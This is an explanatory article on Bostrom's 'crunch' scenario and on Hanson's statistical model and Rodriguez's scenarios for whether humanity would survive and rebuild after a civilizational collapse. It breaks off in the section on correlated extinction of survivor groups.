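# Can Humanity Recover from the Collapse of Civilization? Hanson, Rodriguez and the "Crunch" View

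## What a "crunch" is and what is in dispute

A "crunch" is a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses the chance to develop much further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning in 2002, in a classification of ways humanity's future could go permanently wrong. One possible cause is a permanent collapse of civilization. A nuclear war or a plague could kill most people and stop the power stations and supply chains that kept the others alive, and the survivors' descendants could remain farmers or foragers for as long as the species lasts. The economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Luisa Rodriguez have made the main attempts to work out how likely that is. Both expect that survivors would probably rebuild if there were enough of them.

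### Bostrom's four classes

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. The scope of a danger can be personal, local or global. Its intensity is either "endurable", meaning that the victims can recover or cope, or "terminal", meaning that it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal. It threatens to annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

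The second half of that definition includes disasters that leave people alive, but not everyone uses it. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review article, limits the term "existential risk" to risks of extinction for the purposes of the review. Under that narrower usage, a crunch would not be an existential risk.

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names that echo T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" and the title of a book by the philosopher John Earman. Three of the definitions refer to "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of beings with minds, bodies and lifespans greatly enhanced by technology.

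- **Bang:** an accident or a deliberate act of destruction wipes out intelligent life fairly suddenly.
- **Crunch:** human life continues in some form, but humankind can never develop into posthumanity.
- **Shriek:** humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimper:** a posthuman civilization arises and then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have all but vanished.

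A society that regained the technology of 2002 but never advanced further would still be in a crunch.

Bostrom listed five possible causes, starting with resource depletion or ecological destruction. If a cataclysm destroyed present technology, people might be unable to recover because their ancestors had already dug up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. He added that surviving records of how the technology worked could make recovery easier. The second cause is a misguided world government, or another static social order, that stops technological progress and has enough surveillance to put down any revolt. The third is what he called "dysgenic" pressures, the idea that lower fertility among intellectually talented people might slowly erode a population's abilities. Bostrom largely dismissed this one because IQ scores had been rising and natural human evolution is too slow to matter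 before other developments overtake it. The fourth is technological arrest, in which the step to posthumanity is too hard. The fifth is a catch-all for whatever nobody has foreseen.

Of the four that he named, only resource depletion is mainly a story about civilization falling and failing to get up again.

### From crunch to "permanent stagnation"

In 2002 Bostrom wrote only that it was "not completely certain" that a fallen civilization would arise again. He leaned further towards recovery in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he found it "hard to think of a plausible collapse" that people would survive but could never rebuild from.

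Bostrom (2013) then revised the scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He replaced posthumanity as the standard with "technological maturity", a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. The new classes are human extinction before maturity; permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity; flawed realization, in which it reaches maturity in a dismal and irreversible way; and subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity in good order but later loses its prospects.

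Permanent stagnation is the old crunch under another name, more or less, and Bostrom gave it three subtypes:

- **Unrecovered collapse:** humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never gets it back.
- **Plateauing:** progress flattens out, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity.
- **Recurrent collapse:** civilization falls and recovers again and again, through a very long run of cycles that ends in extinction.

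The static world order from the 2002 list of five crunches reappears here as an example of plateauing. That list had no separate entry for recurrent collapse.

The 2013 paper also contains Bostrom's clearest statement about the burden of proof. He wrote that one might expect people to rebuild eventually, even after a complete collapse of global civilization, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse must give "an account of why recovery would not occur". In a footnote, he suggested three possible reasons: the permanent destruction of some critical resource, an irreversible degeneration of the human gene pool, or a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down civilization and can't be erased from human knowledge. He didn't assign a probability to any of them.

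### What there is to disagree about

A crunch is permanent by definition, so it makes no sense to ask how often humanity would recover from one. A collapse that people later reverse is instead what Bostrom calls an endurable disaster, however many people it kills. In 2009 he described such a collapse as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but allowed that in our moral attitudes we should perhaps regard both kinds of disaster as unimaginably bad.

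The disagreement is over how often a collapse would turn into a crunch. People living in the aftermath could not settle it, because a slow recovery and a permanent stagnation might look exactly alike a thousand years after the collapse.

Some crunches don't require a collapse, so this dispute doesn't affect them. Even if it were certain that survivors of a collapse would always rebuild within a few centuries, a world government could still freeze technology, or the last steps to maturity could prove too hard. A rebuilt civilization would face both dangers again.

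What remains splits into a survival question and a recovery question. Do enough people live through the collapse to continue the species? If they do, do their descendants rebuild? Write *s* for the chance that enough people survive and *r* for the chance that their descendants rebuild, given that they do. The chance that a collapse is never reversed is then 1 − *sr*, which is the sum of two parts:

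- (1 − *s*), the chance that the survivors die out
- *s*(1 − *r*), the chance that they live on without rebuilding

The first part is extinction and the second is a crunch, and both are existential disasters by Bostrom's definition. With made-up values of 95% for *s* and 90% for *r*, the chance of extinction is 5% and the chance of a crunch is 9.5%. If *s* drops to 50% and *r* stays the same, the chance of extinction rises to 50%, but the chance of a crunch falls to 5% because there are fewer futures with survivors who could stagnate. So someone can be pessimistic about survival without thinking a crunch is likely.

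This distinction is a little too sharp, because a population that takes a very long time to rebuild remains exposed to natural dangers and may die out before it recovers.

### Hanson, Rodriguez and the debate that did not quite happen

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), Hanson used a statistical model of disaster sizes to estimate how often a disaster would leave too few people to carry on the species. Rodriguez wrote two long posts for the Effective Altruism Forum with funding from the Forethought Foundation. In one, from 2020, she asked whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. In the other, a companion draft she made public more than two years after writing it, she asked whether a collapse would lead to indefinite technological stagnation.

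Neither Hanson nor Rodriguez uses the word "crunch", cites Bostrom on the matter or presents the work as a reply to him, so the texts do not support treating them as optimists who answered Bostrom the pessimist. Bostrom did thank Hanson for comments on his 2002 paper, and he co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the volume in which the final version of Hanson's chapter appeared (Hanson 2008). In her survival post, Rodriguez set out to test the view of an unnamed "some" who think that a collapse could push the population too low to continue.

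Bostrom did not hold the view that the optimists would need to refute either. He judged a crunch much less probable than a bang, and in 2002 he advised readers to keep the possibility in mind without letting it dominate their thinking. He took no position on how resilient people reduced to stone-age conditions would be: they "may or may not be more resilient to extinction than other animal species". Bostrom and Hanson do disagree directly on one point, since Bostrom worried about used-up resources and Hanson thought they would probably matter little.

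### Collapse, survival and recovery

Hanson and Rodriguez mean slightly different things by collapse. For Hanson, a social collapse is a fall in a society's productivity out of proportion to the disruption that set it off. He compared it to slipping on a staircase, where one slip can lead to another until the climber has fallen dozens of steps. Such a collapse can vary in severity and can happen to one society alone. His historical examples include ancient Sumer, the Roman empire and the Maya.

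Rodriguez set a much higher threshold. She defined civilizational collapse as the failure of all or nearly all of the world's critical systems at the same time, for more than six months. These systems are industrial agriculture, water supply and purification, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government, and they count as having failed when they produce little or none of their usual output. Traditional farming is not on the list, so a great many people could still feed themselves during such a collapse.

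Every past collapse was local, as Bostrom pointed out, and other advanced societies could continue the work of the failed ones. The collapses of Rome and the Maya are therefore evidence about how societies break down, but rather weak evidence about what happens when no intact society remains to trade with or learn from.

Whether humanity could survive depends on the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough people and genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez put it at 100 to 1,000 people, assuming a reasonable balance of the sexes. Hanson used 100 as a reference point because groups of about seventy seem to have colonized both Polynesia and the Americas, and required that the hundred be close enough together to form one community. The colonists were healthy, had working skills and moved into lands full of food, so they are an optimistic model for the survivors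 of a catastrophe. Hanson also mentioned in passing that some estimates of the minimum for a functioning sexual species are as high as 10,000.

The threshold is soft in the other direction too. A group that falls below it faces a higher risk of inherited disease, and with that a higher risk of dying out, but it is not doomed. Rodriguez's example is the Ashkenazi Jews, about ten million people today, who descend from a population of some 350 who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have raised rates of several genetic disorders, and their numbers grew rapidly all the same. (They also had neighbors, and a functioning society around them.)

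Recovery means a return to industrial technology and productivity after a collapse, however long it takes. Hanson defines it as a return to the present levels of both population and productivity. Rodriguez sometimes wrote of re-industrialization and sometimes of regaining current levels of technology. One reader of her draft called the vagueness about recovery a real problem in the field, and another guessed that she meant something like the level of 1945, when people acquired the means to threaten their own existence. The choice of target affects how long a recovery takes more than whether a collapse is permanent, because pessimists doubt that a society could industrialize again.

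Proponents of the crunch view set no time limit on recovery because they think on a cosmic scale. Hanson called it a small matter, on that scale, whether recovery takes a thousand years or a hundred thousand.

### Why the answer matters

Much of the interest in the question comes from an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion years and only the second war would deprive humanity of that future.

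How much greater depends on what the surviving 1% do. Bostrom's most cautious estimate of what is at stake assumes a billion people alive at a time for a billion years, or about 10^16 lives of normal length. If the survivors' descendants rebuild, most of those lives can still happen, and on this reckoning the war was a delay. If they remain hunter-gatherers, the planet can feed only around ten million of them at once, according to a figure Rodriguez cites. That is a hundredth of the population in Bostrom's estimate, and they would have no prospect of leaving the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. A 99% war with no recovery would then prevent nearly as many future lives as a 100% war, and someone who accepts Parfit's argument would have nearly as much reason to prevent the collapse of civilization as to prevent extinction. 80,000 Hours' interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes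 seem unlikely to kill us all* presents the question of whether survivors would recover as very important in practice for anyone Parfit persuades.

Not everyone accepts Bostrom's calculation. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs. As Hanson observed, anyone who cares only about the number of people killed in a disaster will hardly mind whether it kills 99% or 99.9%. The philosopher James Lenman has argued that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, as long as it doesn't happen too soon. Another philosopher, Robert Adams, cared about the distant future for a reason that didn't depend on adding up lives. He thought that people owe some loyalty to the shared human project of seeking knowledge, justice and a better society. After a permanent collapse, the survivors could carry on that project, but most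 of its possibilities would be closed to them.

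## Hanson's statistical model of disaster, collapse and extinction

Hanson's chapter is mostly about survival. He estimates the chance that a disaster and the collapse after it would cause human extinction at between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500,000 a year, depending on an assumption that no one can check against historical data. He gives much less space to whether the survivors would rebuild.

### Why the damage outgrows the trigger

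A productive society depends on what economists call capital. Hanson counts four kinds: natural (soil, ore), physical (tools, buildings), human (health, skills) and social (the firms, laws and governments through which people coordinate). The value of each depends on the others nearby. For example, a nuclear engineer's skills may be worth millions in a rich country and nothing in a poor one. A disaster that destroys some capital therefore also lowers the value of the rest.

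Specialization makes this worse because modern society needs a steady supply of electricity, water, food, heat and transport from separate systems. Hanson thinks a long failure of any one could cause the others to fail. Regions specialize too, so losing one can cripple the others.

People also have weaker reasons to cooperate in a crisis. In normal times they pass up quick gains because others might find out and avoid them later. That matters less to someone who may not live long. Hanson's example is a judge who would normally never take a bribe but might take one to save his life. Other people then expect thieves to go free, and they stop investing in anything that could be stolen. Leaders also have a motive to play down the crisis, and since everyone knows this, people may not believe them even when they tell the truth.

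### The power law

Hanson didn't try to trace the path of any particular collapse. He started instead from a pattern in the sizes of past disasters:

P(S > s) = k·s^(−α)

The left side is the chance, within some short period, of an event whose severity S exceeds a threshold s. (This s is a number of deaths, not the survival chance from the previous section.) The constant k sets how common such events are overall, and the power α sets how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. Hanson collected published values of α for deaths:

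| Type of disaster | α |
|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 |
| Floods | 1.35 |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 |
| Wars | 0.41 |
| Earthquakes | 0.41 |
| Whooping cough and measles | 0.26 |

The most important question is whether α is above or below 1, because this determines whether larger events add fewer or more expected deaths than smaller ones. Terrorist attacks that kill more than 1,000 people are 10^1.4, or about 25, times rarer than those that kill more than 100. They are typically ten times as deadly, so each tenfold increase in size adds only about 40% as many expected deaths as the one before. For wars, a tenfold increase in size makes an event only 2.6 times rarer, so each increase adds nearly four times as many expected deaths as the last.

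More generally, the expected deaths from events between sizes a and b are proportional to b^(1−α) − a^(1−α) when α is below 1, so the largest events account for most of the deaths. With a world population of 6.6 billion, roughly the figure when Hanson was writing, about three quarters of the expected deaths from wars that leave survivors would come from wars that kill more than 660 million people. No war has come close to that size, so the conclusion depends on the power law holding far beyond the recorded events.

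Hanson saw a possible sign of social collapse in these numbers. The energy released by earthquakes has a power of about 1, but their death toll has a power of 0.41, so deaths seem to rise faster than the physical shock. He allowed that this could have other causes, for instance if most buildings withstand moderate shaking but fall down in strong shaking.

### What happens when the law runs out of people

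A power law has no upper limit, but a disaster cannot kill more people than are alive. To estimate the chance of extinction, Hanson had to decide how the number killed, D, levels off as the severity, S, approaches and passes the total population, T.

Hanson's first rule is a hard cutoff. The 2007 manuscript gives it as D = max(T, S), but then even the smallest disaster would kill everyone. He must have meant min(T, S), so that the death toll equals the severity, up to the whole population. Under this rule, the chance of an event that kills everyone is roughly 1 in 1,000 each year, or about 10% over a century.

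A simple calculation roughly reproduces that figure. The chance that a war with at least 1,000 deaths grows to 6.6 billion deaths is 6.6 million to the power −0.41, or about 1 in 625. If such a war breaks out every two years, the chance is about 1 in 1,250 a year.

Hanson's second rule is a soft cutoff:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

Subtracting D from T gives the number of survivors, L = T²/(S + T). A disaster with a severity equal to the whole population now kills only half of it. To leave fewer than 100 people, which Hanson takes as the point of no return, S must be about 66 million times the population. He put the yearly chance of that at 1 in 500,000, and the chance of leaving nobody at less than 1 in 3 million. (These figures don't quite fit the first one. Starting from 1 in 1,000, the formula gives about 1 in 1.6 million for fewer than 100 survivors.)

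We can't tell from history which rule is right, because the two rules hardly differ for disasters of the size that people have lived through. At the severity of the Second World War, which killed about 3% of humanity, the death tolls they predict differ by about 3%. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives estimates ranging from 8 million to 36 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China. Errors of that size would hide any difference between the rules.

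The gap comes from an assumption about how much people vary in their ability to resist a disaster. Hanson explains the hard cutoff as the case where survival depends mainly on the disaster's strength, and the soft one as the case where individuals differ a lot, perhaps because of distance, stockpiles or health. To see how much variation he needs, suppose each person survives with probability e^(−vS/T), where v is that person's vulnerability. If v is 1 for everyone, the expected number of survivors is T·e^(−S/T). If v instead follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected number is exactly Hanson's T²/(S + T).

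| Assumption | Severity that leaves fewer than 100 | Yearly chance, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff | about T | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance survival, everyone equally vulnerable | 18 × T | 1 in 3,300 |
| Soft cutoff, vulnerability varies | 66 million × T | 1 in 1.6 million |

Nearly all of the reduction comes from assuming that a few people are tens of millions of times less vulnerable than average, and very little comes from luck alone. The only evidence Hanson cites for such survival is a study of bacteria and spores under extreme shock pressures.

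Some variation is surely real. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across a wide range of environments, which favors something softer than the hard cutoff. But nobody has measured whether people on remote islands are ten times or ten million times safer than people in cities, and the answer must differ between a war and a plague. Cirillo and Taleb used a formula very close to the middle row of the table to cap war deaths at the world population, but they were estimating average losses and offered no theory of who survives.

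Our species' survival so far provides a rough check on Hanson's model for earthquakes. Hanson gives earthquake deaths the same slope as war deaths and a third of the frequency, so the hard cutoff implies that an earthquake kills everyone with a chance of about 1 in 3,000 a year. But our species has lasted at least 200,000 years, and *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes from this that the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes together is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. The comparison is loose because early foragers had no cities for earthquakes to destroy, but either the power law or the hard cutoff must fail for earthquakes well before extinction. Our survival can't rule out the hard cutoff for wars, because nobody had weapons of global reach until the last century.

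### Do wars follow a power law?

Hanson knew that other curves might fit the data as well. He called the dispute over which curve to use beyond the scope of his chapter and took the power law as a reference case. He added that people should worry less about disasters whose largest events are rarer than the power law predicts.

Later estimates of α for wars are also mostly below 1, though they tend to be higher than Hanson's 0.41. Stephen Clare and Rani Martin, in *How bad could a war get?*, reviewed seven works that fitted a power law to battle deaths. In Hanson's form, the estimates range from 0.35 to 0.74, with a mean of 0.60. (Most papers give a number that is higher by 1, because they describe the chance of an event of exactly a given size.) Cirillo and Taleb's figures for 565 conflicts since the year 1 give an α of about 0.67. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) also lists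 earthquakes and pandemics among the disasters with an α below 1.

Small changes in α have a large effect when extrapolating this far. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives a value equivalent to 0.53 for wars between states. Using that value in the rough calculation above lowers the hard-cutoff chance from 1 in 1,250 a year to about 1 in 8,000.

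They also offer a reason why wars get so large. In yearly data on battle deaths from 1946 to 2008, fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier from one year to the next as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. A model built on these swings reproduces the sizes of wars between states over the past 200 years, provided that the fighting is more intense than in civil wars. This gives the power law a possible mechanism as well as a fit to past data. However, the model doesn't show whether escalation would continue once a war had killed a billion people and wrecked the economies of the countries fighting it.

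Most studies don't test alternatives to the power law. Clare and Martin found only two that did, and in both the other curves also fitted well. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, a 2026 study of deaths per event in those conflicts, considers only the power law, on theoretical grounds, and does not assess how well it fits.

The choice of curve can matter even more than Hanson's choice of cutoff. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo fitted 111 types of curve to yearly battle deaths, as a share of humanity, in the deadliest tenth of years since 1816. The best power law gave a yearly extinction chance of 0.0122%, or about 1 in 8,200. His preferred estimate, the median of the hundred best-fitting curves, was about 6 in 100 trillion. Curves that fitted almost equally well gave estimates from zero to 15.7% a year.

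Grilo took this as a reason to think that, judging by the historical record alone, extinction by war is extremely unlikely. In a comment on the post, Clare replied that Clare's earlier estimates had probably been too high, but that one extinction-level war in 15 trillion years was far too low for a world with some 12,000 nuclear warheads. Aaron Clauset, who led the escalation study, told Grilo that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". That seems right to me about estimates for the most extreme wars, including Hanson's.

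Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, still applied Hanson's exponent of 0.41 for wars to biological warfare, in what they called a "naive power law extrapolation". They replaced the cutoff with a guess that one in ten biological wars with more than 5 billion deaths would end in extinction, and estimated an extinction risk of about 1 in 2 million a year.

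### Refuges for foragers

Hanson's practical advice depends on whether the cutoff is hard or soft. With a hard cutoff, a disaster almost never leaves a population close to the minimum, so he saw little point in preparing for that case and favored preventing large disasters instead. If the cutoff is soft, a few extra survivors could save the species, and he proposed building refuges to protect them.

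Hanson imagined a refuge of secret rooms deep in a mine, with supplies and a way to watch the surface and block the entrance. Desperate people might loot a refuge, so it would have to be isolated, well defended or hidden. He doubted that modern machines and books would help much inside, because a hundred people can't run an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. He suggested filling refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they use. These people could take turns living in a protected region outside to keep their skills fresh.

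Hanson also wanted to reduce the number of survivors needed. A sperm bank might supply the genetic diversity that a small group lacks, and more advanced technology might bring the minimum down to a single fertile woman. He claimed that cutting the requirement from 1,000 people to 10 would help as much as making disasters fifty times rarer. But in his own model, the chance of ending up with fewer than N survivors is proportional to N^α, with α = 0.41, so a hundredfold cut in N reduces the risk by a factor of only 100^0.41, or about 6.6. A factor of fifty would require an α of about 0.85. Elsewhere in the manuscript he says that halving the requirement equals a 25% cut in the rate of disasters, which is correct for an α of 0.41. A sixfold reduction in risk would still be a large benefit if the soft cutoff is even roughly right.

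Later work on refuges has paid more attention to rebuilding. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) treats a refuge as a way to keep people alive and let them restore civilization afterwards. Isolation may not always be necessary. Terra Daily's *How will humans survive a global catastrophe?* (2022) describes a paper, co-written by Baum, on how China and Western Australia served as refuges during the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. But both places had working governments and supply chains, which a refuge from social collapse would lack.

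### Twenty thousand years

Hanson expected the survivors to forage again, then farm, then industrialize. He wrote that once they could share innovations and grow as fast as early farmers did, humanity should return to its present population and productivity within twenty thousand years.

Early farmers doubled their numbers about every thousand years. Growing to 6.6 billion takes about 19 doublings from 10,000 people and 26 from 100, so the estimate works for a population that already has 10,000 farmers.

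The estimate also leaves out the time spent foraging. By Hanson's figures, ancient hunter-gatherers doubled their numbers once every 250,000 years. At that pace, growing from 100 people to 10,000 would take about 1.7 million years, more than eighty times his estimate for the whole recovery.

But a small group on empty land could grow faster than the foragers' average, which reflects how slowly they learned to live in new kinds of places. The founding groups on which Hanson based his threshold went on to fill Polynesia and the Americas. At 1% growth a year, 100 people become 10,000 in about 460 years. Survivors who kept some crops and knew how to plant them could also skip much of the slow domestication that held back the first farmers, in which case twenty thousand years might be far too long.

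However, fast growth only gets the survivors as far as a well-populated farming world. They would still have to industrialize, and Hanson gives no separate argument that they would. He describes how rising density and easier travel let people specialize enough to support industry the first time, and he expects a small population to "retrace the growth path of our human ancestors". He dismisses the problem of used-up resources in one parenthetical sentence, saying without a citation that growth rates don't seem to depend much on natural resources.

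Hanson tried to estimate the chance that enough people survive, and he more or less assumed that their descendants would rebuild. He called his analysis "very crude and initial". It lends little support to the view that humanity would recover from a collapse, and under the hard cutoff it implies that extinction through collapse is a serious danger within a century.

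## Rodriguez's scenarios for surviving a collapse

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez (2020) tried to work out what survivors would eat, whether they would fight and how they would find one another, details that Hanson's model leaves out. She imagined three catastrophes, took the death toll of each as given, and asked whether humanity would die out within about a generation. She didn't estimate how likely the catastrophes were, and she set aside slower routes to extinction, such as an unrelated second disaster or centuries of stagnation.

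Rodriguez gave each verdict in words, with a corresponding range of probabilities. Grilo (2022) quotes the ranges in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*.

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction is... | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None (for example, a pandemic) | "exceedingly unlikely" | below 0.01% |
| 90% | 800 million | Infrastructure and climate (a nuclear war) | "very unlikely" | 1–10% |
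| 99.99% | 800,000 | Infrastructure and climate (a nuclear and biological war) | "fairly unlikely" | 10–30% |

One sentence in the post calls extinction "fairly likely" in the third case. A commenter pointed out that this looked like a mistake, since the wording is "fairly unlikely" in both the summary and the conclusion.

Rodriguez called her analysis a first step. She relied on expert interviews, academic papers, popular books and rough calculations, and noted how long she spent on each question, which came to between 13 and 23 hours in total. She told 80,000 Hours that the wider project, which also covered recovery, took her about a year at half time. She spent five to ten hours on whether people could survive without modern food, water and power, but only an hour or two on whether they would fight, and at most three hours on the problems specific to the third case.

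### Half the population dead

Rodriguez doubted that losing half of humanity would cause a collapse. Four billion people would remain, with roads and power stations intact, and most of the experts she interviewed thought it extremely unlikely that every critical system would fail everywhere. But Lewis Dartnell, who co-supervised her research and wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization, thinks a collapse is likely at that death toll or even a lower one.

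Pessimists argue that modern systems save money by sharing reserves, which lets one failure spread to the rest. Rodriguez cites an experiment in which volunteers ran imaginary power companies that each served ten cities. Some volunteers could send surplus power from one city to another. In computer simulations, their companies were 35 times more likely than the others to fail in all ten cities at once.

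One commenter thought even Rodriguez was too pessimistic about this case, since half as many people would need half as much food. Farming makes up only about 5% of the world economy, and most of it goes into luxuries such as meat. The survivors could use the best half of the farmland and oil wells, and end up with more food and fuel per person than before. Food production per person didn't break down after the Black Death either.

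Another commenter expected industry to collapse anyway, because workers would stay at home during a pandemic heading towards that death toll. The commenter had looked into replacing them with soldiers and concluded that it wasn't feasible. A surplus of workers helps only if they turn up. But people who stay at home to avoid infection can go back to work when the danger passes, so their absence explains a shutdown better than a collapse lasting many years.

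### Food and the grace period

Rodriguez then assumed a collapse anyway, as a baseline for the worse cases. The survivors would start with a "grace period", Dartnell's term for the time they can live on leftover supplies while learning to feed themselves. She estimated that these supplies would support billions of people for several months to a year. A year later, she gave 80,000 Hours much lower figures for the same case: under a week for supermarket food and a week or two for grain.

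One commenter estimated that rationed food would last about seven months if the catastrophe struck at the end of the year, but only about half as long if it struck at the worst time, just before the northern harvest. Rodriguez also left out farm animals, which another commenter estimated could provide hundreds of billions of daily rations. Every hundred billion rations would feed four billion people for another 25 days.

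Rodriguez's scenario is violent because there is so little food for so many people. She expected armed groups to seize the supplies and let others starve until only 10 to 100 million people were left. The remaining stocks might then last the survivors between a year and a decade. In her scenario, a pandemic kills four billion people and the collapse then kills nearly all of the other four billion. The commenter who defended the resilience of farming strongly disagreed with this forecast. Sociologists also find that people mostly cooperate after disasters, but Rodriguez noted that victims of ordinary disasters can expect help to arrive.

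Survivors might not learn the skills they needed in time. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected stories of well-equipped European explorers who died in places where local people were thriving. Members of Franklin's expedition, for example, starved in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. In a popular survival handbook, Rodriguez found nearly all the knowledge that would have saved Henrich's explorers. She acknowledged that reading about a technique is not the same as mastering it, but survivors would also have knives, lighters and plastic bottles.

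Rodriguez's better argument is that one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. If only a tenth of them could keep farming, more than 50 million people would know how to feed themselves from the first day. That is 50,000 times her highest estimate of the minimum viable population.

There would be enough land for them. Rodriguez cites an estimate that traditional farming could feed up to three billion people. Her figure of ten million for how many people hunting and gathering could feed is less secure. A commenter found that the source she cites gives ten million as the actual world population in 8000 BC, and that another of her sources puts the maximum at 100 million.

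### Nuclear winter and fallout

In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and dims sunlight for years, causing crops to fail. Rodriguez cites models of a war between the United States and Russia in which temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5 to 10°C in the Southern. She thought farming would remain possible in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in parts of South America and Central Africa. The cooling would last ten years at most, and people elsewhere would have to survive it on fish, stored food and cold-tolerant crops.

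Rodriguez assumed the war would also destroy 55% of supplies, because about that share of people live in nuclear-armed countries or countries allied with them. She still expected the rest to last between a year and a decade, probably closer to a year. She thought between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of the 800 million initial survivors would live through the famine and fighting.

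Some readers found a 1–10% risk of extinction too high. One pointed out that 800 million was roughly the world's population in 1750, and that yields of some major crops have risen by more than 600% since then. But much of that rise depends on fertilizers and pesticides, which a collapse would take away. Another commenter warned that people would need the hardiest crops in the tropics, but these mostly grow far away, so someone would have to move the seed a long way. Refugees might also overwhelm the places where farming was still possible.

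Fallout is a smaller threat to the species. An older study found that a 10,000-megaton war would leave lethal fallout on about 30% of the land in the Northern Hemisphere. The American and Russian arsenals now hold about 2,500 megatons, so Rodriguez scaled the figure down to 7.5%. This could still kill billions, because most people live on a small part of the world's land, but most of the land would be free of lethal fallout. A commenter added that the danger also fades quickly.

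Rodriguez also worried that some of the world's 440 or so nuclear power reactors might melt down without staff. A reader replied that people would probably have time to shut them down, and that the Chernobyl disaster had directly killed fewer than 50 people by 2005. Another reader objected that an emergency crew had contained Chernobyl, and that an unattended meltdown could be much worse. But Chernobyl contaminated less than 60,000 square miles, much of it lightly, while Australia covers nearly three million square miles and has one reactor.

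Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. In *Extinction of the human species*, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts two teams. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, and one between India and Pakistan more than two billion. Reisner and colleagues expect much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere. Critics object that Reisner's team simulated only 40 minutes of fire in an American suburb instead of a firestorm in a dense city.

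Even the higher estimate supports Rodriguez's view that extinction is unlikely. Xia's team used a world population of about 6.7 billion, so about 1.7 billion people would remain, twice as many as at the start of Rodriguez's second case. ÓhÉigeartaigh also concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

### Eight hundred thousand survivors

In the third case, food stocks are no longer the main problem. Rodriguez calculates that even the scarcest supplies would last 800,000 people for 50 years if nothing spoiled, so the limit is how long the food keeps. The new danger is that the survivors might live in groups too small to sustain themselves and never meet.

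Rodriguez estimated how far apart the groups would be by spreading them evenly over the land. Each group of ten people would have an area about the size of Oxfordshire, roughly 40 kilometers from the next group. Each group of 100 would have an area about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area, roughly 140 kilometers from the next. She assumed that the groups would be looking for each other and ignored mountains and oceans. On the other hand, survivors would gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and could light fires on hilltops or repair radios. Some would also have cars for a while. Rodriguez claimed that gasoline would keep for five years, but a commenter said three to six months.

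The groups might also avoid each other for fear of disease or attack. Rodriguez thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all stay apart for a whole generation, because larger communities can divide up work.

Rodriguez's minimum of 100 to 1,000 people comes from Hanson's chapter and the works cited there, according to a reply in the comments, so it is not an independent check on Hanson's threshold of 100. The lower figure may be slightly too low. In a discussion of *The Risk of Extinction From Non-AI Threats Seems Really Low*, a reader quotes Dartnell on genetic evidence that about seventy breeding women founded the Maori population of New Zealand, and the whole group would have been a little over twice that size. Rodriguez used 300 in her interview with 80,000 Hours.

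A small population with enough people to breed can still die out from a failed harvest or disease. Rodriguez guessed that the chance of extinction would pass 50% once the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate. Replacing Hanson's threshold with that range raises the risk under his soft cutoff by a factor of 6 to 15.

Grilo drew straight lines between Rodriguez's guesses to cover other death tolls, then combined them with forecasts from the website Metaculus. This gave a 0.3% chance of extinction through nuclear war this century. More than half of that comes from wars that kill over 95% of people, where the arithmetic seems to be wrong. Grilo used an average extinction risk of 55% for such wars when they damage both infrastructure and the climate, but the straight lines give about 14%.

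### What if the groups share the same fate?

Rodriguez's central argument is that humanity dies out only if every group does. Suppose there are *n* groups, each of which dies out with probability *p*, and the fate of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of extinction is then

p^n

If 800 groups each have an independent 99% chance of dying out, the chance that they all die out is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups, it is 45%.

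Now add a common shock, such as a disease that reaches everyone, which kills all the groups with probability *c*. The chance of extinction becomes

c + (1 − c)·p^n

This can never be lower than *c*, no matter how many groups there are. The table applies a 5% common shock to her figures for 800,000 survivors.

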